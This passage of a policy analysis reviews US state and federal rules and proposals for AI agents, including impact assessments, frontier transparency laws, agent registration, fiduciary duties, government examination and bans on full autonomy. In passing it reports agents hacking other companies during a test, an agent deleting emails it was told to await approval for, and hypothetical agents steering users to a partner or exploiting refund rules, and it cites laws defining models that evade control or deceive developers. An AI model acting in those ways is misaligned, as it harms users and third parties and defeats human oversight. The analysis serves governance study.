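Much of this also counts against narrower duties. Notices and transparency reports are forms of disclosure, and Guha and colleagues think disclosure works only if people can understand it, act on it and check it. A job applicant who learns that an agent will rank her CV can understand the notice, but she can do little about it if every employer in her trade uses a similar agent. Guha and colleagues favour reporting of harmful incidents, so that regulators can learn where the problems are before they write detailed rules. They also want the government to look for ways to oversee outside auditors.

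The essay appeared before agents were in wide use, and its doubts about how much language models add to catastrophic risk are less convincing now. Its arguments about the design of rules don't depend on those doubts. But they seem weaker against a deployer's impact assessment than against a general rule about models, because an assessment starts from one use and the people it affects. The retailer could notice that it was about to remove the best predictor of job performance, while someone writing a national guideline could not.

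### Colorado's 2024 law

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage people because of characteristics such as age, race or disability. It applied to systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, decisions about education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

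Both developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. The developer of a recruitment agent would have had to give its customers a description of the agent's uses, training data, limitations and tests, along with whatever they needed for their own assessments. It would also have had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems and tell the state's attorney general about any risk of discrimination within 90 days of discovering it.

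The retailer using the agent would have needed a risk management programme and an impact assessment, renewed every year and within 90 days of any substantial change. The assessment would have covered the agent's purpose and benefits, the risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it, data inputs and outputs, performance measures, and monitoring plans. The retailer would also have had to notify applicants, give rejected applicants the reasons, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal to a person where technically feasible.

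Colorado's AI Act would have required an assessment from a private employer that Article 27 of the EU AI Act leaves out. The employer did not have to publish it, but the attorney general could demand a copy. A company that followed the rules gained a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care.

When Governor Polis signed the Act, he warned of a "complex compliance regime" for developers and deployers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). He set up a working group to revise it. Legislators failed to amend the Act in the regular session of 2025, and in a special session that August they only postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

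In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the Act. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the company argued that parts of the Act violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. The attorney general agreed not to enforce the Act while xAI sought an injunction. The court made this agreement an order and extended it to any law that replaced the Act in that legislative session.

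The replacement, SB 26-189, passed both houses by overwhelming majorities, and Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the old Act was due to take effect. The repeal shows how much opposition an assessment mandate can attract, but not whether the assessments would have worked, since no company ever had to write one under the old Act.

### What Colorado put in its place

The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the court blocks it. It covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a decision in much the same areas as before. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the change as a move from a comprehensive governance framework to one based on disclosure.

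| | 2024 Act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None; existing discrimination law still applies |
| Developer | Documentation for deployers; public summary; reports of discrimination risks to the attorney general | Documentation for deployers; notice of important changes |
| Deployer, before a decision | Risk management programme, impact assessment and notice | Notice |
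| Deployer, after a decision against someone | Reasons, correction of data, and human appeal where technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem; this right to a delay ends in 2030 |

Under the new law, for example, a retailer would tell an applicant on its application page that an agent will help to decide. If the retailer turned her down, it would have 30 days to explain the decision and the agent's part in it. She could then have factual errors in her data corrected and ask for a human review. The reviewer would need training and the authority to overturn the result, and would have to look at the evidence and not simply defer to the agent.

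This could help her more than an assessment in a file she will never see. Supporters of narrower duties can also point out that the retailer has to do most of the work only when something has gone wrong. Suppose it rejects 10,000 people a year and 5% of them ask for a review, which takes 20 minutes. The reviews would take about 167 hours, roughly a month of one person's work. If half of them asked, the reviews would take ten times as long, and the retailer might argue that this was no longer "commercially reasonable".

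The weakness of this approach is that each applicant learns only about her own case. A 58-year-old might learn that the agent marked her down for having no recent training, but not that it did the same to most applicants over 50, and the new law does not require the retailer to find out. The law does stop developers and deployers from using contracts to shift liability for their own discrimination. She could still sue under Colorado's discrimination laws, but she would need evidence of a pattern, which an impact assessment might have provided.

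EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects that the new law drops the duty of care, the risk programmes, the assessments and the reports to the attorney general. It adds that many of the industries most likely to use these systems are exempt, and that individuals cannot sue under the law. The exemptions are broad. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the law treats insurers as compliant if they fall under Colorado's separate insurance rules on algorithms, and largely exempts health care organisations covered by federal privacy law. The law also excludes some uses, including fraud prevention.

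EPIC's criticism is most persuasive on discrimination that applicants cannot see. It is less persuasive on the exemptions for insurers, which have their own rules, and on the ban on private lawsuits, because the 2024 Act had the same ban.

For AI agents, the greater problem is that both laws cover only decisions about people in certain areas of life. A refund agent falls outside them, and probably outside the EU's high-risk rules too. An office agent that deletes a company's files also falls outside both laws, because it is not making a decision about anyone. If a manager uses that agent to rank applicants, the retailer owes the applicants a notice, but the agent's supplier generally owes nothing unless it knows about the use.

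Companies also have little time to prepare, because the attorney general's deadline for issuing rules on the explanations is 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. Those rules may define "materially influence" more precisely. For now, the term means that the system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A retailer would probably meet that test if its recruiter read every CV but started with those the agent ranked highest.

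### Where California still requires assessments

Colorado gave up assessments, but California has kept them. Its privacy agency's rules, in force since January 2026, require larger businesses to assess the risks of several uses of personal data, including selling it and using automated technology for significant decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or health care. A business must complete the assessment before it starts a new activity, or by the end of 2027 if the activity is already under way. It must update the assessment at least every three years and within 45 days of a material change. Starting in April 2028, it must also send the agency summary information.

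California's provisions on automated decisions come closer to an autonomy trigger than anything in Colorado's law. They count a technology as automated decision-making only if the business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves every ranking without reading it does not meet that standard.

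A retailer could therefore avoid this trigger by giving a competent recruiter real control, although it might still need an assessment for other reasons, such as handling sensitive data. In Colorado, the recruiter's control would make no difference if the agent's ranking still affected the outcome. California's rule rewards human control, as Interface's liability scale would, but it leaves a business to judge whether its reviewers are paying attention.

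The two states also give applicants different rights. Morrison Foerster points out that Californians can opt out of automated decisions and ask about them whatever the result, while Coloradans mostly gain rights after an adverse outcome. An employer recruiting in both states would need an opt-out process for California and an explanation process for Colorado. Companies complain about this sort of conflict, though a large employer could offer both processes to everyone.

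California's SB 1119 also requires assessments for chatbots used by children. That duty depends on who uses the system, so it would apply to a chatbot that takes no actions.

### Reports from frontier developers

Laws on the most advanced models take the narrower approach by requiring transparency reports from a handful of developers. They place no duties on the thousands of businesses that use those developers' models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, was the first such law.

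SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a short report with each new model of that size, including its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. In their reports on new models, they must summarise those risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

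The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The ways a model might cause such harm include carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as theft if a person did it. They also include evading its developer's or user's control. Autonomy therefore affects what a large developer must study and report, but not which developers the law covers.

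The most unusual duty covers models that a company uses internally, perhaps before anyone outside knows they exist. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also send summaries of its assessments of this risk to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This goes further than the Autonomy Passport, which would not require registration until a model is about to be released. But the public does not see the summaries, and the developer decides how to assess the risk.

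Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company during a test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, might not meet either condition. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

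New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to SB 53, and the amended Act dropped the ban. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who must report incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

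The similarity between these two laws weakens the complaint about conflicting state rules, at least for frontier developers. A company can write one framework for both states and meet New York's shorter deadline everywhere. The complaint is stronger against laws on automated decisions, because California and Colorado define the term differently.

The compute threshold is a more serious defect because, according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 stayed below it. SB 53 counts compute from the later stages of training as well as the first. If Anthropic's figures do too, the law did not require a transparency report for most of those releases. Anthropic could publish reports anyway, but a law that relies on companies to do so adds little. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions.

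| Law or bill | What triggers it | Role of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Material influence on an important decision about a person | None |
| California privacy rules | Several uses of personal data, including significant decisions without human involvement | Part of the trigger for decisions |
| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk |
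| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same compute and revenue thresholds | Part of the definition of the harm |
| H.R. 8094 (federal bill) | Risky capabilities, number of users, downloads or training compute | None |

### Proposals in Congress

The last bill in the table would use other criteria besides compute. Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced H.R. 8094, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, in March 2026. It would cover a company offering a general-purpose model that had more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, took more than 10^26 operations to train, or performed well at tasks that could pose a significant risk to areas such as security, health or civil rights. A popular Claude model trained below the compute threshold would very likely qualify because of its number of users.

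The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would have a year to write the detailed rules. Companies would have to describe their training data, the model's purposes and limitations, how they respond to incidents, and how the model performs on tests in areas including medicine, cybersecurity and hiring. They could use an existing system card to comply, and could withhold details to protect security if they explained each omission. Fully open-source models would be exempt.

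In a statement from the Office of Representative Sara Jacobs (2026), Lawler argues that Americans deserve to know how these systems are built, what data they use and where the risks are. Americans would learn much less about agents from the bill, because its list of required information does not mention the tools a system can use, the actions it can take or the point at which it stops for approval. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Lawler also sponsored, deals with agents directly.

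H.R. 8094 also shows that a disclosure bill can be vague and burden small companies. A model is covered if it "could be easily modified" to perform well at risky tasks, which might describe almost any capable model. The bill applies to companies that provide "services from" a covered model, so a ten-person firm selling a refund agent built on a popular model might have to comply. The firm would have lighter duties than the model's developer, because it could link to the developer's disclosures and report only its own significant changes. Small firms would also get templates, help from an FTC adviser and three months without penalties.

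In September 2026, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford introduced the AI Systems Transparency Act. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that the FTC would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The same senators had earlier written to AI companies about their system cards. In that letter, published by the Office of Senator Britt, they called the cards the closest equivalent to nutrition labels.

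Guha and colleagues had used the same comparison as a warning. US food regulators stopped randomly checking nutrition labels decades ago, and government auditors concluded in the 1990s that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. A shopper could still send a product to a laboratory, but nobody outside an AI company can check a statement about an unreleased model in that way, so transparency reports need outside verification.

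A narrower option is to require reports only when something goes wrong. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from the Office of Representative Nathaniel Moran, describes a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. Moran justifies the bill by pointing to systems that can evade human oversight, but the duty would depend on how advanced a model is, not on how independently it acts. Guha and colleagues recommend a similar approach. Incident reporting would produce evidence about real failures at a modest cost, but only after they happened.

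Industry groups mostly accept transparency rules if there is only one set. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports that TechNet, a technology trade group, supports federal transparency regulation. Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist, told the publication that companies might be wary of letting the agency write the rules because critics accuse it of becoming political.

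Many supporters of narrower duties therefore also want Congress to override state laws. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework would help consumers and industry only if it replaced the states' rules, because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a model statute that combines transparency for frontier systems with a three-year "national learning period" to prevent such a patchwork.

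A June 2026 House draft would override state laws on the development of models. It would threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act much more than Colorado's new law, which mostly regulates how companies use AI to make decisions. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Under a law like that, companies that asked for a single federal law might end up with heavier duties than California's.

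Opponents want Congress to set a minimum and let states add to it. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen in a letter to the Senate. The groups argued that transparency would keep falling short without binding safety standards, and that Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Overriding the states would also end the comparison that has just begun between Colorado's law, which relies on notices, and California's, which still requires assessments.

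None of these federal proposals has become law. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported in December that AI bills were still in committee and that members were already planning for the Congress that convenes in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

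## The case for going further: registration, outside audits, duties of loyalty and bans

A company can publish an accurate report about a dangerous agent and release the agent anyway. Under California's SB 53, for example, large developers send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, but they do not need the state's permission to continue that use. Supporters of stronger measures argue that a company that reports on itself may play down a danger, or disclose it and proceed, because it earns money from the agent while other people bear much of the harm.

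A misleading report and an ignored warning need different remedies. An outside auditor can expose a misleading report but usually can't stop a company that ignores a warning from releasing its agent. A ban can, whatever the company has reported. Disclosure puts some pressure on companies, since customers can leave and courts can use a company's own warnings against it. But customers don't have this influence over an agent that a company runs only internally.

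### Registering agents that act for consumers

In July 2026, US Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, or AI AGENT Act (S. 5051). It covers agents that people authorise to act for them on online platforms with more than 50 million US customers. A shopper could choose an agent from any registered company, and the platform would have to let it buy goods, manage accounts and post content on the same terms as the shopper. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, platforms could not simply shut out other companies' agents or favour their own. Perplexity accuses Amazon of wanting to do this.

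The discussion draft that Warner released in June would require a company to register with the FTC before its agent could use a platform's interface. The FTC could accept the company's own statement that it meets the terms. The FTC or a certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft leaves open whether the agent has to wait for that evaluation, so it might make purchases for six months based only on its provider's statement.

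Certification bodies would publish standards and periodically check whether companies meet them. The FTC would presume that a certified company complies unless evidence showed otherwise. The FTC could not recognise a certification body that earned most of its revenue from a single agent provider or platform. But a body that earned a fifth of its revenue from each of five agent companies would qualify, even though all five would want certification to be easy.

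Registered agents would have to protect users' data, follow users' instructions, avoid benefiting at users' expense, and keep real-time records that users could ask to see. No contract could waive these duties. The FTC could remove a company from the register for violations and seek fines, counting each affected user as a separate violation.

Unlike the Autonomy Passport, this register offers companies a right of access to the largest platforms. The strongest objection is that a company could avoid the register and its duties by building an agent that controls a user's browser and visits a site as the user would, and hoping that platforms fail to notice. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address such agents. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* adds that the prerequisites for private and secure access are not yet in place.

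The register depends on disclosure because the FTC and the certifiers need companies' statements and records to evaluate. It would not require an impact assessment or cover the refund agent from earlier sections, which acts for the retailer, not the shopper.

### A duty of loyalty

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a user who asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and picks the more expensive offer because its provider has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, the legal duty to put the client's interests first.

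Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, that disclosure would not solve this problem. A notice about commissions would not tell the user that the $425 offer existed, and many users have no time to study such notices or no better agent to switch to.

The brief proposes making developers and deployers fiduciaries, so that the law would require them to act in the user's best interests within the task the user has delegated. The duty would fall on companies because software has no legal personality and no assets to pay damages. Courts are unlikely to stretch existing agency law this far, so Congress would have to create the duty, starting in regulated fields such as health care and finance. Companies would have four obligations:

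- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees
- not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests
- use data from the task only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else
- obtain consent before certain high-stakes actions

Disclosure is therefore only part of the duty. A travel company that disclosed its commissions could still breach the duty by booking its partner's hotel when a cheaper and better one was available.

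Enforcement would be the hardest part. The shopper in the example has lost $25 and does not know it. If this happened in a million purchases, users would lose $25 million, but none of them would have much reason to sue. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits are not enough, and also want companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC. They would tighten Warner's register too. His draft would require NIST to develop standards for verifying an agent's identity and authority, but would not make registered companies use them.

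An investigator would also need to know which offers the agent passed over. Warner's draft requires records of "actions taken", and ignoring the $425 offer may not count as an action. A law based on loyalty should require agents to record the main alternatives they found.

An earlier proposal to treat online platforms as fiduciaries for their users' information never took hold in law. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, says it failed because platforms lack a defined purpose, meaningful delegation from users and the kind of trust fiduciary law requires. An agent with a specific task and a user's payment card fits those conditions much better. The duty could still be expensive. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the similar duties in Warner's bill to strain businesses that rely on advertising and push them towards subscriptions or flat fees.

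### Why loyalty to the user may not protect others

An agent can serve its user faithfully by harming someone else. For example, a shopping agent might learn that a retailer pays most refund claims below €50 without asking for evidence. The agent could benefit its users by claiming a refund on every purchase below that amount. The retailer would lose money, and would probably respond by raising prices or refusing honest claims more often.

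Warner's draft prohibits an agent from causing foreseeable harm "to the user", with no matching duty to anyone else. Platforms could block an agent that repeatedly facilitates fraud, and ordinary fraud law would still apply to a user who knew what the agent was doing. But the draft also lets users have records deleted, so someone who used an agent to run a scam could tell it to erase the evidence. Lawyers also owe their clients loyalty, but they may not help them commit fraud. A law requiring agents to be loyal needs a similar limit, and it should preserve records that an investigator might need.

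Many of the people at risk are not users. When a retailer runs a recruitment agent, the retailer is the user, so an agent loyal to it might well treat applicants unfairly. An impact assessment would still be necessary because it has to cover everyone the agent may affect.

### Outside examination of the largest developers

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a federal law that would send government examiners into the largest AI companies. Rocco's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance* presents the proposal as a response to security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

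The blueprint covers developers that have started training at least one model with 10^26 operations or more and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI concedes that compute is an imperfect measure and wants the regulator to eventually adopt a definition based on capability. The rules would apply to models that a company uses internally as well as those it sells.

Each developer would first publish a safety framework covering five risks: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; cyberattacks; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; and autonomy, including loss of control. The developer would explain how it tests for each risk, which results would make it act, and when it would stop development or release. SB 53 already requires a framework, but ARI objects that state laws do not guarantee an adequate one. A federal regulator would therefore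 set minimum standards and update them periodically, without ever reducing the margin of safety.

Examiners would then check whether each developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets the federal standards. At first, the government would conduct every examination. Once an official certified that enough accredited private verifiers existed for a particular risk, each developer would choose a verifier to examine it alongside the government. In the final phase, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. The government would permanently conduct a share of the examinations, and only the government would impose penalties or judge whether frameworks are adequate.

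ARI has stronger safeguards against auditors who favor developers than Warner's draft does. Developers would pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, and a verifier could earn only a limited share of its revenue from any one developer. Verifiers would have to rotate, and a marked difference between two examinations would prompt a review. Passing an examination would not protect a developer from lawsuits.

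The blueprint, unlike most audit schemes, also covers a company that discloses a danger and proceeds anyway. Senior officials could order the company to halt a model's development, internal use or release, or to recall a model already in service. The order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

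The most serious objection is that there may be too few experts to do the checking. ARI acknowledges that no healthy market for private verifiers exists and that one may never emerge. If the law covered six developers, the government would have to check both compliance and adequacy for five risks at each one, or 60 examinations per cycle. It would need the same scarce experts that the EU's AI Office has trouble hiring.

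Examination cannot replace disclosure, because the examiners start from the developer's framework and records. It would not replace a deployer's impact assessment either, since an examiner at an AI company would learn little about a retailer's customers.

### Reports on automated AI research

Some highly autonomous agents are used only inside the companies that build them, where they write code, run experiments and may help develop the next model. ARI would require developers to report on this work to the government every quarter, and within four business days of any major change. ARI based this timetable on the reports that publicly traded US companies file with their regulator.

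The reports would give the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of the agents' output that people examine. They would also cover whether reviewers have enough time and information to judge that output, and whether they can intervene before the company uses it. Suppose agents at one company produce 10,000 code changes a week and people examine 500 of them, or 5%. If the agents doubled their output and the company hired no more reviewers, the next quarterly report would show that the rate had fallen to 2.5%.

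Most of this information would stay confidential, but the government would publish an annual report combining the companies' figures. In an October news report, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) describes ARI's framework as a way to give the federal government a closer look at how AI helps to develop new models. A federal task force was shaping the government's relationship with developers at the time.

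The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants much of the same information but would rely mostly on companies to disclose it voluntarily (Fist, Khan and colleagues, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, 2026).

| | ARI | Institute for Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Figures on automated research | Mandatory and mostly confidential | Voluntary and mostly public |
| Risk management | Published framework that meets federal standards | Published framework |
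| Serious incidents | Mandatory reports to the government | Mandatory reports to the government |
| Documents describing how a model should behave | No separate duty | Mandatory publication |
| Outside scrutiny | Government examiners, later joined by accredited verifiers | Government staff placed inside companies, and a network of outside evaluators |

Fist and colleagues argue that publishing figures would let outside experts study how quickly automation is advancing, and that most leading companies already know the general technical results. But voluntary disclosure conflicts with one of their own criteria, that policy should not put more cautious companies at a disadvantage. A company that admitted to reviewing only 5% of its agents' work would attract criticism that a competitor that disclosed nothing would avoid. Mandatory disclosure seems better for such figures, because companies with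 weak oversight have the most reason to withhold them.

The case for mandatory incident reports is even stronger. Fist and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had hacked other companies. They also want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates advanced models, at least $84 million a year, enough for a staff of 184. ARI's examiners would need similar support.

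### Government testing before release

Another of Warner's bills, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their most capable models at least 21 days before release. This would include everything needed to run each model, including its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, could test how the model might affect their systems. Developers would also have to register the model with NIST.

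A new board of government and outside experts would determine which capabilities make a model dangerous enough for the law to cover it. This should identify dangerous models better than a compute threshold does. But the definition includes models that someone "could" modify to perform well at dangerous tasks, which makes it vague in the same way as H.R. 8094.

A developer that denied the NSA access would have seven days after a warning to withdraw the model and grant access. After that, it would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on the market. For a company earning $10 million a day from the model, the minimum fine would be only 1% of that income.

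The main objection is that the tests would not bind anyone. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that developers would not need the government's approval and would not have to fix the problems that the NSA found. The bill also does not specify what happens if the NSA needs more than 21 days. A company could learn that its model helps attackers break into power grids and still release it on schedule, though the government would at least know about the danger and could warn the grid operators.

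Companies can already submit models for voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409, up to 30 days before release. In practice, the government may be doing more. According to ARI, the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. In August 2026, Warner and four other senators sent a letter criticising such case-by-case decisions and the opaque standards behind them (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The bill would make testing more predictable, though it would not give the government power to block models.

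Like the Autonomy Passport, the bill would apply only as a release approached. It would therefore miss agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face, even though Warner cited that breach when he introduced his bills. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes a separate, voluntary system for reporting safety incidents.

NSA tests would replace some of the company's own disclosure, because the government could test directly what the model can do. They would not replace an impact assessment, because the NSA would test the model without the tools, data and customers that a retailer later gives its agent.

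### Promises to the White House

Six companies have promised to accept outside auditors without waiting for a law. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.

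The Accord's greatest advantage is speed. If the companies keep to the timetable, they will have auditors about three months after signing, while Warner's bills are still pending in Congress. But the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against except the companies' own rules. The companies will also hire the auditors themselves, without the fund and limits on revenue that ARI proposes. The deadlines are only promises, so a company that missed one would not be breaking the law.

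Leading AI companies have also proposed a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees US stockbrokers, according to King & Spalding. ARI rejects self-regulation and says only the government should set standards and impose penalties. The Accord could still help create the market for verifiers that ARI's plan lacks, since six large companies will need auditors at once. Those auditors will depend on what the companies show them, and the public will learn little unless someone publishes the results.

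### Banning fully autonomous agents

Margaret Mitchell, who helped to create the model card, and three colleagues at Hugging Face would stop companies from building the most autonomous agents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* describes five levels of control. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between fixed paths; at the third, it selects a tool and what to do with it; and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest, it writes and runs new code.

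Mitchell and colleagues reach their conclusion by asking how greater autonomy affects values such as accuracy, efficiency and safety. Some benefits increase, because an agent that needs less guidance can do more for its user. But an early mistake can spread through later steps, and an agent that is free to write and run any code could override human control. An attacker who hijacked such an agent could steal confidential information and use it to find more victims. Because safety failures can cost lives, they prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also opposes full autonomy.

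To justify a ban, supporters would have to show that the extra risk at the highest level of autonomy outweighs the extra benefit, and that this is not already true one level below. Mitchell and colleagues describe the risks and benefits but don't measure them, so their argument cannot establish which levels a ban should cover.

The paper also defines a fully autonomous agent in two different ways. In the text, it is one that writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints". In the table of levels, any agent that creates and runs new code is at the top. A ban based on the table's broader definition would cover ordinary coding agents. The narrower definition in the text might have allowed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had meant to confine them to an isolated test environment. Neither definition would cover the refund agent, however long it ran unsupervised, because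 it uses only fixed tools.

Other researchers would set different rules for different kinds of agents. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) warns that applying the same standards to very different agents would create unnecessary barriers for some and dangerous gaps in oversight for others.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) proposes limiting how many consecutive steps an agent can take on its own. It argues that developers can identify and remove harmful individual actions in advance, so the danger comes mainly from long sequences. With a limit of ten steps, an agent could complete a six-step refund alone but would have to stop 19 times during a 200-step coding task.

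A regulator could enforce a limit on steps more easily than a ban, because it could count the steps in the agent's log. But a single step can do a lot of damage if the agent has a tool like the one described earlier, which pays 50 refunds at once. Frequent stops may also add little safety if users approve almost everything, as users of Claude Code did.

Human control can also fail with semi-autonomous agents. Genasci Smith and colleagues recount how a security researcher at Meta told an agent built with OpenClaw, a free open-source framework, to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval. The agent deleted emails anyway. She had asked it to act semi-autonomously, but the software evidently did not enforce her instruction. A law that permitted only semi-autonomous agents would therefore have to require approval steps that the agent cannot skip.

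A ban would make disclosure and assessment unnecessary for the agents it removed, but a regulator would first have to find those agents. Because Mitchell and colleagues object to developing them as well as selling them, the regulator would need to know what companies build and test internally, probably through reports and examinations like ARI's. It would be much less likely to find someone who downloads a model and lets it run code on a home computer. Agents just below the ban's threshold would remain legal, and their deployers would still have to work out whom the agents might harm.

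## Whether high autonomy can be defined and measured for legal purposes

A duty triggered by autonomy works only if companies can tell in advance whether it covers their agents and regulators can check the answer. Much of the disagreement between the four positions is about whether this is possible. Supporters of the trigger need a scale of autonomy that works in practice. Defenders of existing law avoid the problem by looking at an agent's purpose instead, and most transparency laws are based on training compute or revenue. Those who would ban fully autonomous agents need the clearest definition, because any agent that met it would be prohibited.

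### Five levels based on the user's role

Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by what the user does. The examples in the table all start from the earlier request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI.

| Level | User's role | Example | User's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search queries and completes lines of code | Complete; the agent acts only when the user asks or approves |
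| 2 | Collaborator | The agent reads and summarises papers while the user analyses the data | The user can edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, and asks the user which topics to explore further | The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or wants the user to confirm the report's format | The user resolves problems and signs off consequential actions |
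| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report alone | The user can read the log or switch the agent off |

High-autonomy agents are those at Levels 4 and 5. A refund agent that pays claims of up to €200 on its own and asks for approval above that would be at Level 4. If it needed no approval for any claim and the retailer could only watch it or switch it off, it would be at Level 5.

A law aimed at high-autonomy agents would have to distinguish Level 3 from Level 4, and the difference can depend on how an agent phrases a question. In Feng and colleagues' example, a Level 3 agent might ask what format the user wants for a report, while a Level 4 agent chooses a format and asks the user to confirm it. A developer could reword a few such questions and argue that its agent now fell below the law's threshold.

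Feng and colleagues also leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. A retailer can require approval for refunds above a set amount in euros. A similar rule is much harder to write for an office agent that sends emails, because a short message can do more damage than a long one. The scale still helps developers decide how much to involve users, which is its main purpose, but a statute would need more exact definitions.

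### Certifying a level

Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and surroundings. The issuer could be a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company.

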